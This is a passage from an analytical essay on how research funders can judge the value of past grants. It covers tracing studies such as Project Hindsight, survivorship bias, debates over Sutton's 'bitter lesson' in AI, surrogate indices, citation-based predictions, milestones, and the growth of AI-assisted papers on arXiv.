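Government laboratories produced about 40% of the events, industry about 28%, and the two working jointly about 20%. Most events again came late in development. This time Lyons and colleagues warned readers not to conclude that basic research mattered less. They said they could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory and found critical events all along the way, but had chosen to count only improvements over the previous model. They also said that basic research directly supplies the foundations of new weapons, usually well before a programme begins. That is plausible, but their tally can't support it because it left such work out. They recommended that the army maintain strong laboratories of its own, one of which Lyons had once directed.

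Medicine had a similar argument. In 1976 Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps published *Scientific Basis for the Support of Biomedical Science*, which started from the ten most important clinical advances in heart and lung medicine of the previous few decades, as chosen by physicians, including open-heart surgery. With the help of consultants, Comroe and Dripps identified 529 key articles that had made the advances possible, and found that 41% reported work with no clinical aim. They counted an article as clinical if it mentioned even a passing interest in a disease. When they sorted the same articles by type of research instead of aim, about 62% were basic, so either figure could be used to argue for basic science.

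The study's weak point was that the choice of key articles depended on the judgment of the authors and their advisers. Jonathan Grant and colleagues re-examined the study in 2003 and concluded that its method was neither repeatable nor reliable. When they used citations to trace advances in the intensive care of newborn babies, they found a far smaller share of basic research. This is a good reason not to apply the original 41% to medicine as a whole, though it doesn't prove that figure wrong, because newborn care is a different field.

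### What happened to the failures?

All of these studies share a deeper flaw, which better rules for counting would not remove. They start from successes, so they say nothing about similar research that led nowhere. A funder choosing between directed and undirected research wants to know how often each kind succeeds. Tracing shows something else, namely how often each kind turns up in the history of a success. Bayes' rule connects the two:

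P(success | undirected) = P(undirected | success) × P(success) / P(undirected)

The left side is the chance that an undirected project succeeds. A tracing study estimates only the first term on the right, the share of successful projects that were undirected. To calculate the left side, the funder also needs the overall success rate and the share of all projects that were undirected.

Suppose a study finds 100 key projects, 70 of them undirected and 30 directed. If funders had paid for 7,000 undirected projects and 1,000 directed ones, the success rates would be 1% and 3%, which would favor directed research. If they had paid for 1,000 undirected projects and 3,000 directed ones, the rates would be 7% and 1%. The traced histories would look identical in both cases. Arguments from the history of a whole field also need to account for what else people tried. One example is the "bitter lesson"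 that AI researchers draw from the success of methods that rely on computing power.

Hindsight did have some data on spending. The Defense Department spent about $10 billion on science and technology over the period, while industry and other federal agencies spent about $6 billion. Hindsight credited 85% of the events directly to the department, which is more than three times as many per dollar as the other funders produced. This is better evidence than a count of events alone, but Hindsight counted only contributions to weapons. Most of the other funders weren't trying to build weapons, and any benefits of their spending to medicine or farming were left out.

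The final report acknowledges that the project studied only successes and had no control group, but still concludes that management styles that appeared less often among the successes must have worked less well. That doesn't follow, since they may simply have been less common. The report also uses the Navaho missile to show why failures are hard to study. The missile never entered service, but its guidance systems and rocket engines contributed to so many later weapons that the teams repeatedly traced work back to it. An evaluator in the late 1950s would probably have listed it as an expensive failure.

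The same problem affects smaller lessons. The Hindsight teams found that some researchers whose peers disagreed with their approach moved away, found new money and produced something important. These cases support having several independent funders, but nobody counted the researchers who moved away and produced nothing. The teams also found that work on a successful idea typically began within days. Quick funding may well help, but ideas that went unfunded for years and were then abandoned would never have appeared among the 710.

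### What tracing is good for

Tracing is most useful for testing sweeping claims, because one well-documented case can refute them. The history of the transistor refutes the claim that recent basic science never matters to weapons, and Hindsight makes it hard to believe that better weapons usually come from a single breakthrough. On most of the systems, the teams found signs of 100 to 150 contributions since 1945, so a funder who claims sole credit for one of these systems is almost certainly wrong.

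If directed basic research commonly takes nine years to reach a product and undirected research takes 20 or more, a review after ten years will favour the directed programme even if undirected research is better in the long run. The true delays may be longer, since a study covering a limited period can't include the slowest cases.

Case histories can also show how knowledge travelled. Hindsight's teams found that it moved largely through personal contact between researchers and engineers, and Lyons and colleagues found the same nearly 40 years later. It is sensible for funders to encourage such contact, but measuring how much difference it makes would require a study that also followed unsuccessful projects. Such a study would start with every grant made in a given year and trace each one forwards.

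## A verdict drawn from history: the "bitter lesson" about AI research

Tracing studies work backwards from one product at a time. Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards), tried to judge 70 years of AI research as a whole. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he argued that general methods that can use ever more computation are "ultimately the most effective", by a wide margin.

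Researchers now use this verdict to choose what to work on. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy writes in his blog post *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025) that people who build large language models routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it will automatically benefit from extra computation. They treat the answer as a sign of whether the idea will work or is even worth pursuing.

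### The thesis and its four cases

Sutton's explanation is that the cost of a unit of computation has fallen exponentially for decades, while researchers tend to plan as if the amount available to them were fixed. If it were fixed, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to do better. But over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project", far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform the others. Sutton names search (trying out many possibilities) and learning as two methods that seem to scale without limit.

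Sutton's full thesis is that researchers often build their knowledge into AI systems, which always helps in the short term but in the long run stops helping and even holds back progress. The breakthrough, he says, eventually comes from an opposing approach that scales up search and learning. Knowledge and computation could work together in principle, but Sutton says that in practice time spent on one is time not spent on the other, researchers become attached to their approach, and built-in knowledge makes a system harder to scale.

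Sutton gives four cases:

- In chess, most researchers had tried to capture what good players understand about the game. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive, deep search. This case is meant to show that a crude method with enough computation can beat a sophisticated one.
- Go followed the same course about 20 years later. Researchers had put enormous effort into using knowledge of the game to avoid search, and Sutton calls that effort "irrelevant, or worse". The winning programs also learned by playing against themselves, so Go brings in learning as well as search.
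- In speech recognition, entrants to a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Statistical models that did much more computation beat them. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, later went further in the same direction with even less human knowledge. Sutton uses this case to show that the pattern repeats within one field.
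- In computer vision, researchers used to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed features. Modern networks keep little more than convolution, which applies the same small filter all over an image, and perform much better.

These are four famous successes, and Sutton does not list general methods that used a great deal of computation and failed, so the essay has the same weakness as the tracing studies. It improves on them in one way, because Sutton describes what the losing side was doing in each case.

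### Human design inside the winning systems

About a week later the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied, in *A Better Lesson*, that the winning systems were full of human knowledge. Convolution, for example, is a human design that spares a network from learning that an object can appear anywhere in the picture. Without it, Brooks thought, training would take many orders of magnitude more computation. Brooks also described a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. Engineers could build that ability in, or collect and label a training set large enough to teach it, but Brooks counted both as human work and called it "sleight of hand" to ignore the second.

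Sutton already concedes the point about convolution in the essay, and he has never argued for doing without design. In a September 2025 podcast interview, *Richard Sutton*, Patel suggested that the essay accepts that hand-tuning works and claims only that it scales much worse than computation, and Sutton agreed. A year later, in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton said that the field needs "fancy algorithms", provided that they scale. There is also some evidence that researchers are building fewer assumptions into their systems over time. A commenter on Hacker News, a technology forum, notes that computer vision moved from hand-made features to convolutional networks and then to vision transformers, which assume less about images than convolution does.

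This reply saves the thesis but makes it less useful. If good design is acceptable as long as it scales, a funder has to know in advance which designs will scale. Convolution would have been hard to judge, because it builds in human knowledge about images and yet helped neural networks win.

Brooks also wanted to count the total cost of each approach, including electricity and the human effort that goes into data. Many of the networks of 2019 cost so much to train that only very large companies could afford it. Counting total cost is a fair demand from a funder's point of view, and Sutton's essay doesn't address it. He uses "most effective" to mean best performance in the end, regardless of cost.

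### The hardware lottery

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) offers a different explanation of why some research ideas succeed. An idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, rather than because it is better than the alternatives.

Hooker's main example is the neural network. Researchers had invented backpropagation, the standard way of training these networks, by the 1960s and reinvented it twice by 1988. In 1989 they combined it with deep convolutional networks. Yet the field took about three decades to accept deep networks as promising. Hooker blames ordinary processors, which handle instructions one after another and pass data through a narrow channel to memory. Neural networks multiply large grids of numbers, which is much faster when many small calculations run at once.

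Graphics chips, developed for video games and animation, turned out to be good at training neural networks. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team did the same task with two processor cores and four graphics chips. If gamers hadn't paid for those chips, a historian writing in 2019 might have drawn a different lesson about AI research.

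Hooker's argument weakens any claim that neural networks won on merit alone, but it does less damage to Sutton's claim that hand-built knowledge loses. Hooker's own history shows that the available tools favoured knowledge-based AI for a long time. Its researchers had two programming languages suited to logical rules, LISP and Prolog, and several of the special machines of the 1980s also favoured logic programming, yet knowledge-based methods still lost. The winners in Sutton's cases also ran on different kinds of hardware, including special chess machines and, later, graphics chips. The hardware lottery therefore seems to explain which general method won, and when, better than it explains why general methods won at all.

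The two ideas conflict more sharply over what to fund next. Hooker describes capsule networks, a design meant to fix some weaknesses of convolutional networks. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for today's networks. A reviewer who asked only whether capsule networks scale with available computation would reject them, though the chips might be the reason they scale badly. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same worry that transformers, the design behind most language models, may be crowding out text diffusion, a rival way of generating text. But it also points out that concentrating on what current chips do well can speed up progress. Hooker admits that it is hard to work out whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

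*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) replies that researchers can influence the lottery by writing algorithms for chips that don't exist yet, which helps create a market for those chips. This advice is expensive to follow, since by Hooker's figures a new chip typically takes two to three years to develop and costs $30 million to $80 million.

### A claim with no deadline

Sutton says that general methods win "in the long run" without saying how long that is. If a knowledge-based system is still ahead after ten years, a believer can answer that there isn't enough computation yet. An anonymous Hacker News commenter raised the practical problem that the lesson may or may not apply to interesting periods between "now" and "my entire career."

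It is possible to put a date on the claim, given two numbers that Sutton doesn't supply. Suppose a general method needs K times as much computation as is now affordable to match a knowledge-based rival, that the rival has stopped improving, and that affordable computation doubles every T years. The general method catches up after

years = T × log₂(K)

Hooker puts the growth in microprocessor performance from 1980 to 2010 at three orders of magnitude, or one doubling about every three years. At that rate, a method that needs ten times more computation catches up in 10 years, and one that needs a thousand times more catches up in 30. The wait is proportional to the doubling time, T. Brooks cited computer architects who thought T for a single chip was heading towards twenty years, which would stretch the thousandfold case to about two centuries. Sutton's argument relies on the falling cost of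 computation in general, so graphics chips and larger data centres count too. Anyone who uses the lesson to reject a proposal should be willing to estimate both T and the extra computation needed, K, because without those estimates no outcome could show that the lesson was wrong.

Sutton has since made a more modest claim. Patel asked whether the lesson would still hold once AI systems could do AI research themselves. Human effort loses to computation because it grows more slowly, but the effort of artificial researchers building in knowledge by hand would grow as fast as the computation that runs them. Sutton questioned the premise, then called the lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history" that needn't apply to the next 70 years. That is a sensible view of a historical pattern, and it means that a funder needs another reason to think the pattern will continue.

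### Tests with data

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure the pattern in computer vision. They randomly sampled about 200 papers a year from a leading conference, from 2005 to 2024. Three language models read each title and abstract and scored the paper from 0 to 10 on five questions, such as whether it relied on learning instead of engineering and whether its method would improve with more computation. Yousefi and Collins then compared each paper's total score with its citation count.

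Scores for learning and for scaling rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020. The link with citations came and went:

| Year of paper | Change in citations per extra point | Share of variation in citations explained |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | +3% (not reliable) | 0.7% |
| 2011 | 0% (not reliable) | 0.0% |
| 2015 | +15% | 17.0% |
| 2017 | +20% | 13.3% |
| 2019 | +6% | 2.1% |
| 2021 | −2% (not reliable) | 0.2% |
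| 2023 | +10% | 6.3% |

The middle column converts the paper's log-scale coefficients to percentages. Yousefi and Collins conclude that following the lesson has become more important for a paper's impact. The figures fit a narrower claim, that the scores predicted citations best while deep learning was taking over computer vision and less well once nearly everyone used it.

The results for search fit Sutton's argument poorly. Scores for search did not rise as the others did, and in every year from 2016 to 2021, papers with higher search scores got fewer citations than papers with lower search scores but the same scores on the other questions. Yousefi and Collins advise caution about such comparisons because the five scores overlap a great deal. The instructions to the models also blur the line between search and learning, since they list gradient descent, the procedure that trains almost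 every neural network, as a kind of search and deep learning as an example of learning.

More seriously, the study measures whether vision researchers adopted general methods and cited each other for doing so. The results would be the same if deep learning were merely fashionable. No human experts checked the scores, although the three models agreed moderately well on four of the five questions. The models were also trained on text written after deep learning became dominant, so hindsight may have affected their scores.

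Experiments can compare the methods themselves. According to Wikipedia's *Bitter lesson* article, *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* found that general techniques for keeping training stable did much better than improvements designed specifically for reinforcement learning. This is closer to what a funder wants to know, but it compares methods at one moment, and Sutton's claim is about what happens as computation grows.

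A better test would work out how much of AI's progress came from computation, how much from data and how much from better algorithms. But these causes multiply each other's effects, so the credit is hard to divide. Suppose new chips alone would raise a score by 10 points, a new algorithm alone would raise it by 5, and the two together would raise it by 40. The chips add 10 points if they come first and 35 if they come second, so their share of the credit is either a quarter or nearly nine-tenths. Hooker's account of neural networks suggests that the real case was similar, with the algorithms of 1989 achieving little until the right chips were available.

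The 2012 breakthrough in vision shows how hard it is to credit computation alone. A network called AlexNet beat earlier systems at labelling photographs by more than 10 percentage points, and Yousefi and Collins credit a huge new set of labelled images, better network designs and graphics chips. Sutton gives a similarly mixed account of AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go. He told Patel that it was mostly a scaled-up version of an earlier backgammon program, with a new way of searching. The kind of data also matters. Brown University (2026) says that the lesson has held in vision for some time, but that models of three-dimensional objects need far fewer examples than models of flat images. If that is right, some of the progress that Sutton attributes to computation can come from better data instead.

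### Do language models confirm the lesson?

Sutton and the people who build the most successful AI systems of the 2020s still disagree about what the lesson means. Many builders regard language models as its best confirmation, since the models improve steadily with more computation. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026 that he still held a hypothesis he had written down in 2017, and that Sutton's was "basically the same". But according to Stellar Moments, which summarises the interview, Amodei's hypothesis includes the quantity and quality of data, the length of training and a suitable training objective as well as raw computation.

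Sutton told Patel in 2025 that language models use massive computation but are "also a way of putting in lots of human knowledge", because they learn from text that people wrote. Sutton expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, which would make language models another example of an approach that relied on human knowledge and lost. Brooks made a similar point in 2019, that human work had moved into the training data, but used it to argue against the bitter lesson rather than against language models.

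Patel replies, in StationLM's quotation, that fossil fuels are not renewable, but using them did not lead civilisation to a dead end. Human text might likewise be a good start, even if later systems learn mainly from experience. Sutton accepts that this is possible in principle, but says that in every past case people who started from human knowledge got locked into it. Karpathy takes a position in between. TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports that he agrees that language models involve human choices at every stage and that the field may be exploring too little. But he doubts that the success of self-taught Go programs carries over to the real world, because Go is a closed game with fixed rules.

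Sutton's position in 2026 is a little softer in one respect. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton called language models a positive example because they allowed an enormous increase in useful computation, and a negative one because the supply of human text will eventually hold them back. When the interviewer suggested that artificial training data could get round this limit, Sutton called it "a big mistake". Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, explained that people still have to decide which artificial data is any good. The interviewer pointed out that some self-driving car companies had trained their systems largely in simulation, with good results. Javed replied that teams of engineers had to keep correcting the simulators.

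Sutton is backing this view with a new company. *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026) reported in July that the company aims to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. At a conference in Shanghai the same month, Sutton said that artificial general intelligence might take another 5, 10 or even 20 years (胡, 2026, *图灵奖得主理查德·萨顿*).

A funder therefore can't use the lesson to choose between the two sides, because Anthropic and Sutton's company can both cite it. The lesson may not settle the matter afterwards either. If the next great system starts as a language model and then learns from experience, Amodei could credit the scaling and Sutton could credit the experience. Language models have improved a great deal since Sutton criticised them in 2025, which counts against any suggestion that they were about to stall. It doesn't refute Sutton's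 claim, which was about what will eventually replace them.

### What a funder could have known in 1990

A funder in 1990 who believed everything in Sutton's essay would have backed search and learning. That choice would eventually have been right in all four fields, but the wait would have varied enormously.

| Field | When the general approach broke through | Wait from 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | Already gaining ground since the 1970s | None |
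| Chess | 1997 | 7 years |
| Vision | 2012 | 22 years |
| Go | About 2016 | About 26 years |

The funder could not have used the lesson to predict that chess would take 7 years and Go 26. For vision, even a good forecast of computing power would have been misleading. At one doubling every three years, a processor in 2012 would be about 160 times as fast as one in 1990, but the breakthrough also needed video-game graphics chips, which nobody in 1990 was planning to use to train neural networks.

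The general approach also looked unpromising to most experts. Sutton recalls that researchers used to call search and learning "weak" methods, because they didn't use human knowledge, and knowledge-based methods "strong". AI students were expected to know LISP or Prolog. Anyone building a neural network had to write it in a low-level language, on machines poorly suited to it.

Knowledge-based research was mostly not a mistake for a funder who wanted working systems within ten years. Sutton himself says that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. Suppose that knowledge-based vision research produced one unit of benefit a year from 1990, and that neural networks produced nothing for 22 years and then ten units a year. The neural networks would overtake it in total benefit only in the 25th year. A funder who cared only about the first 20 years would have been right to choose the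 knowledge-based work, but neural networks would have been the better choice for one who counted benefits up to 2026, by 140 units to 36.

A funder who cared about the long run was wrong to put nearly everything into knowledge-based work, and some of the evidence for this was available at the time. Statistical methods had already beaten knowledge-based ones in speech recognition, computing power had been growing predictably for decades, and researchers had argued since the early 1980s that neural networks would need machines that did many calculations at once. This evidence justified spending a substantial minority of the budget on alternatives. It didn't justify abandoning knowledge-based work, though Sutton's phrase "a colossal waste" might suggest otherwise, because the success in speech recognition might not have carried over to other problems.

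It is less clear how a funder should have spent the money for general methods. Private companies were going to make computation cheaper whatever the funder did, and the main algorithms for deep networks existed by 1989, so another grant for algorithms might have changed little. Special hardware was risky. Thinking Machines, which built a famous parallel computer in the 1980s, went bankrupt after its DARPA money ran out. Software may have been a better investment. Hooker says a healthy set of programming tools for neural networks began to appear only in the 2000s. A funder could have paid for such tools in 1990 at a small fraction of the cost of a new chip. With them, more people would have known how to use neural networks when the graphics chips arrived, even though the tools would not have made the processors faster.

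## Citations, patents and milestones as early signs of long-run value

A funder who backed neural networks for computer vision in 1990 would have waited 22 years for a clear result. Most funders must choose their next grants much sooner, so they judge earlier ones by proxies such as citations, patents and completed milestones.

A good proxy has to track the value that the funder cares about, so that projects with higher scores turn out better on average. The choice under review also has to affect that value through the proxy. Exam scores meet the first condition as a proxy for adult earnings, since pupils with higher scores tend to earn more. But they can fail the second, because smaller classes may also raise earnings by improving social skills that exams don't measure, and drilling pupils in exam technique may raise their scores without raising their earnings.

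### Predicting a late outcome from early ones

*The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to estimate a treatment's long-term effect without waiting for it. The method combines two datasets. The older one records early measures and the final outcome for many people or projects, but need not record who received the treatment. The newer one records the treatment and the early measures, but not the final outcome. The researcher uses the older dataset to learn how to predict the outcome from the early measures, and this prediction is the surrogate index. The estimated effect is the difference in average index between the treated and untreated groups in the newer dataset.

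Suppose a foundation awards research fellowships by lottery. In its records of older projects, the best prediction of a project's value after 15 years, in some agreed unit, is

value = 1 + 0.2 × (citations after three years) + 3 × (outside laboratories using the method after three years)

Three years into the new scheme, fellows average 15 citations and 1.5 outside laboratories, while applicants who lost the lottery average 10 and 1. The estimated long-term effect is

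0.2 × 5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5 units per fellowship

and the foundation has it 12 years early.

The answer is right only under three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: nothing else that affects the results differs systematically between the two groups. The lottery takes care of this.
- Surrogacy: for projects with the same early measures and the same starting characteristics, knowing which ones had a fellowship would not improve the prediction of their final value.
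- Comparability: the early measures predict final value in the new data just as they did in the old.

These two sets of data can't reveal whether the assumptions hold, because neither contains both the treatment and the final outcome.

Now suppose the foundation also hires a publicist. Fellows' papers gain five citations, but no more laboratories use their methods and the final value doesn't change. The index still shows a benefit of 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit, because its weights come from old data in which citations were earned by good ideas rather than publicity. Athey and colleagues give a similar example of a clickbait advertisement that attracts clicks but no purchases, and recommend using several early measures at once. If the foundation's index used citations alone, the error would be larger. Each citation would have more weight, perhaps 0.4, because citations would also stand in for use of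 the method, and the error would be 2 units.

The index can also miss real effects. If the fellowships train students who later do valuable work elsewhere, neither early measure will show it. (Project Hindsight similarly left out education.) An index can even get the direction of an effect wrong. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes the "surrogate paradox", in which a change increases customers' short-term engagement but makes them less likely to stay.

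Athey and colleagues prove that if surrogacy fails and the outcome has no upper or lower limit, the data can't rule out any size of effect. This is a problem for research funders, whose payoffs have heavy tails and no obvious ceiling. A funder can narrow the range by assuming a limit on the effect outside the early measures, but that limit has to come from the funder's own judgment. In the first example, if the fellowships' effect outside the early measures is at most 3 units either way, and the other assumptions hold, the true effect lies between −0.5 and 5.5.

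The method did well in a test on a Californian job-training programme of the late 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside assigned 4,405 welfare recipients to the programme and 1,040 to a control group. Over nine years, the programme raised the average employment rate by 6.4 percentage points. Athey and colleagues set the later Riverside results aside and tried to predict them with an index built from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

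| Quarters of early data | Effect predicted by the index (points) | Average effect so far (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 10.4 |
| 6 | 6.1 | 11.7 |
| 12 | 6.5 | 10.8 |

With six quarters of data, the index was nearly right, while assuming that the early effect would last would have given an estimate almost double the true effect. With one quarter, the index was much too low. A researcher without the nine-year results wouldn't have known that six quarters were enough.

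This was also a fairly easy case, because the final outcome, average employment over all 36 quarters, included the early quarters, and the other three places had run versions of the same programme. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) also found support for the index in a test on a company's revenue. After the first month, the index's estimates were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. A policy designed to maximise revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably beat what the company was already doing.

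Athey and colleagues hope researchers will build a library of indices, each tested on many programmes. That seems achievable for job training, but doing the same for research would require old projects whose final value somebody had measured. Funders rarely have those, but they do have complete citation histories, so most studies of early signs in science predict later citations instead.

### How well early citations predict later ones

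Abramo, Cicero and D'Angelo (2025), in *Enhancing the prediction of publications' long-term impact using early citations*, followed 293,538 publications by researchers in Italy for 11 years, adjusting citation counts for field and year. Citations in the year of publication had a correlation of 0.39 with the 11-year total, which means they accounted for 15% of its variation. After two years the correlation was 0.72, which corresponds to 52% of the variation.

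Waiting a third year improves predictions of a paper's long-run citations. Abramo, D'Angelo and Felici (2019), in *Predicting publication long-term impact through a combination of early citations*, studied 123,128 Italian publications and found that three-year citations and the journal's standing together explained about 80% of the variation in nine-year citation totals. The figure was about 70% in mathematics because papers in that field collect citations slowly. Predictions were also worse for papers with few citations.

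Some of this agreement arises because a nine-year total includes the first three years. *Is Peer-Reviewing Worth the Effort?* (Church, Chandrasekar and colleagues, 2024) avoided the overlap by comparing separate years. For 1,026,798 biomedical papers published in 2016, citations received in 2023 had a correlation of 0.54 with those received in 2017 and 0.69 with those received in 2018. These correlations are useful, but both leave more than half of the variation in 2023 citations unexplained, only seven years after publication.

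Early citation counts seem to predict later totals less well over longer periods. *Which percentile-based approach should be preferred for calculating normalized citation impact values?* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Wang, 2013) cites an earlier finding by Wang that counts over short periods had low correlations with totals after 31 years, and even lower ones for highly cited papers. Those papers matter most to a funder who relies on a few large successes.

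Early citations predict later citations much better than the journal's prestige does. In Church and colleagues' data, papers with at least 20 citations in the year after publication averaged 56 in their fourth year, compared with 30 for papers in *Science*. The 265,090 papers with no citations in the year after publication averaged 1.4. Within two or three years, a funder can learn a good deal about which papers other researchers will keep citing.

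### Papers that nobody noticed for decades

Some papers attract little attention for a long time and then a great deal. Bibliometricians, who study publication statistics, call them sleeping beauties. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, devised a score for them that needs no arbitrary cut-off. Draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its year of publication to its citations in its best year. If c is the number of citations in a given year and ℓ is the height of the line, the paper's "beauty coefficient" is

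B = sum of (ℓ − c) / max(1, c), over all years up to the best one

A paper whose citations rise steadily along the line scores 0. If a paper has no citations until its tenth year, when it gets 20, it falls short of the line in the earlier years by 0, 2, 4 and so on up to 18. These shortfalls add up to a score of 90.

Ke and colleagues calculated the score for 22 million papers. A score of about 33 put a paper in the top 1%. The highest score was 11,600, for a 1906 chemistry paper whose citations rose sharply in 2002. Citations also rose sharply in 2002 for Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on fitting lines and planes to data, a basis of modern statistics, and in 1994 for a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen.

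Bibliometricians disagree about how unusual sleeping beauties are. Ke and colleagues say they are not exceptional, because the scores form a continuous range with no gap between them and ordinary papers. *"Smart Girls" versus "Sleeping Beauties" in the Sciences* (2016) calls delayed recognition a more or less rare phenomenon. Both can be right, since the number of sleeping beauties depends on where one draws the line. Most papers peak early. According to *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015), the chance that a deeply neglected paper will wake up falls rapidly the longer it has slept. So a funder who gives up on a paper after ten quiet years will usually be right, but the few papers wrongly dismissed could be a serious loss if they are unusually valuable.

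Experts in a paper's original field may have trouble spotting the exceptions. About 80% of the 1,000 highest-scoring papers received at least three-quarters of their citations from other disciplines.

However, work can be useful long before it is widely cited. In 1955 Eugene Garfield proposed an index of scientific citations, which led to the database now called Web of Science. His paper attracted little attention for almost 50 years, although researchers used citation indexes for much of that time. The paper became popular around 2000, partly because scholars had begun to argue about using citations to evaluate research.

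### Whether citations and patents measure value

Predicting citations is useful only if citations reflect something worth funding. This also matters outside grant review. Economists have compared the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's funding with ordinary grants by counting top-cited papers, and some tests of AI systems' research judgment treat citations as the correct answers.

Citations can be checked against the opinions of experts who have read the work. In Britain's national research assessments, panels of academics rate the research of each university department. According to *Artificial intelligence technologies to support research assessment* (2022), many studies have found that departments with better citation or journal scores also get better ratings. In business and management, a score based on where departments published correlated at 0.68 with the panel's ratings in 1992.

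That is substantial agreement, but it is little help in judging individual papers or projects, because a department's average hides cases where a weak paper attracts many citations or a strong one attracts few. Panel members also know which journals are prestigious, so their ratings could contain the same errors as the journal score.

Experts are an imperfect standard too, so when they disagree with citations, the citations aren't necessarily wrong. In 2014 the organisers of a leading machine-learning conference, now called NeurIPS, had two committees independently review the same 10% of submissions. Church and colleagues recall that the committees agreed more often than chance, but surprisingly little. A follow-up study found no significant correlation between reviewers' scores and later citations among the accepted papers. This is partly to be expected, because the committees had already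 rejected the papers they liked least, and a correlation is harder to detect within a narrow range of scores.

Patents seem closer to practical value, because somebody thought the invention was worth paying to protect. They are a poor proxy for the value of research whose benefits nobody patents, such as a mathematical proof, a safety standard or evidence that a popular treatment doesn't work. A funder can instead look for patents that cite a grantee's papers. These citations show that people developing a technology knew about the work, but, as with the tracing studies, they don't show that those people needed it.

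A drug's patent comes years before anyone knows whether the drug works. Suppose one patented compound in 20 becomes a useful drug. A programme that doubles its patents by also patenting less promising compounds might produce no more useful drugs than before. The surrogate index's comparability assumption would then fail, because each patent would be less likely to lead to a useful drug than it used to be.

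### What milestones can show

A milestone is a result that a grantee promises to deliver by a certain date, such as a working prototype or a published report. Reaching it shows that the grantee carried out the plan, but not that the plan was worthwhile.

A milestone can show that a project is feasible without showing that it will be useful. Suppose a proposed medical device has a 30% chance of working and, if it works, a 20% chance of being useful to doctors. Its overall chance of success is 6%. A working prototype raises this to 20%, which is a good reason to continue. But the entire increase comes from learning that the device works. The prototype doesn't show whether doctors will want the device, which the funder could learn sooner by asking them.

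In AI governance, reaching a milestone can leave it uncertain whether the result is good or bad. Suppose that Muehlhauser's example grant, with its 40% chance of a large benefit (100 units) and 20% chance of equal harm, supports a campaign for a law, and that the remaining 40% is the chance that the law fails and the grant has no effect. If the law passes, the expected value rises from 20 units to 33, but the chance of harm also rises, from 20% to 33%, and a funder who recorded the law as a success would be ignoring that risk.

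A missed milestone is often stronger evidence than a met one, since a device that doesn't work can't help anyone. But a project can miss its milestones and still prove valuable, as the Navaho missile did. Strict milestones can also penalise good judgment, because a team that finds in its first year that its plan is wrong and changes direction will look worse on paper than one that carries on. Milestones are most useful when they test the assumption most likely to make the project fail and the funder is willing to revise later milestones.

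### When researchers work towards the measure

A proxy can lose its value once people have a reason to raise it, a problem often called Goodhart's law. Olszewski, an economist at Northwestern University, points out that judging researchers by citations gives them an incentive to choose projects that generate citations. Those projects may not be the most valuable. Church and colleagues note that surveys, textbooks, datasets and software tools tend to be cited more than original research, and that a paper that settles a topic isn't cited at all, because nobody writes about the topic afterwards. Good tools and surveys are useful, but a funder who rewarded citations would probably get too many surveys and too few definitive answers.

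Some people buy citations. Church and colleagues doubt that this works for long. A real paper's citations in one year are closely related to its citations in the next, so a cheat would have to keep buying them for years to avoid an obvious anomaly. That is a reasonable answer to fraud, but it doesn't help with honest researchers who choose fashionable topics, because their citations are genuine.

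Using several measures makes gaming harder, as in the publicist example, though determined grantees can learn to raise all of them. It is safer to use proxies to compare whole programmes and not to tie any individual's money to them, because grantees then have less reason to distort the figures.

### AI-written papers

AI has made papers much easier to produce, which weakens publication counts before other early signs. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reported that arXiv, the largest server for papers not yet peer reviewed, received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. Monthly submissions took about eight years to double, then roughly doubled again in two. 闻乐 (2026) reports that submissions to arXiv's artificial intelligence category grew more than sixfold from 2024 to 2026. Moderators were seeing more thin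 papers and more "salami" papers, which split one study into several.

From October 1, 2026, arXiv limited each person to two submissions a month, as a stopgap. Rejected papers count towards the limit. But as the blogger telescoper (2026) noticed, it applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large groups can take turns. The limit also allows 24 papers a year, far more than most researchers used to write. In October, submissions rose again to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), though the number might have been even higher without the cap.

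Some of the growth is real progress. Boboris says that AI tools make parts of research faster and easier, and arXiv allows authors to use them. But if a grantee goes from three papers a year to nine, a funder can't tell from the count alone whether the grantee is three times as productive or is cutting the same work into smaller pieces.

Fabricated references are a clearer sign of careless work. ChatAI describes a study in *The Lancet* of 2.5 million biomedical papers, in which the share containing fabricated references rose tenfold, from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026, but was still under 0.4%. Most of these references probably have little effect on citation counts, because the papers they cite don't exist.

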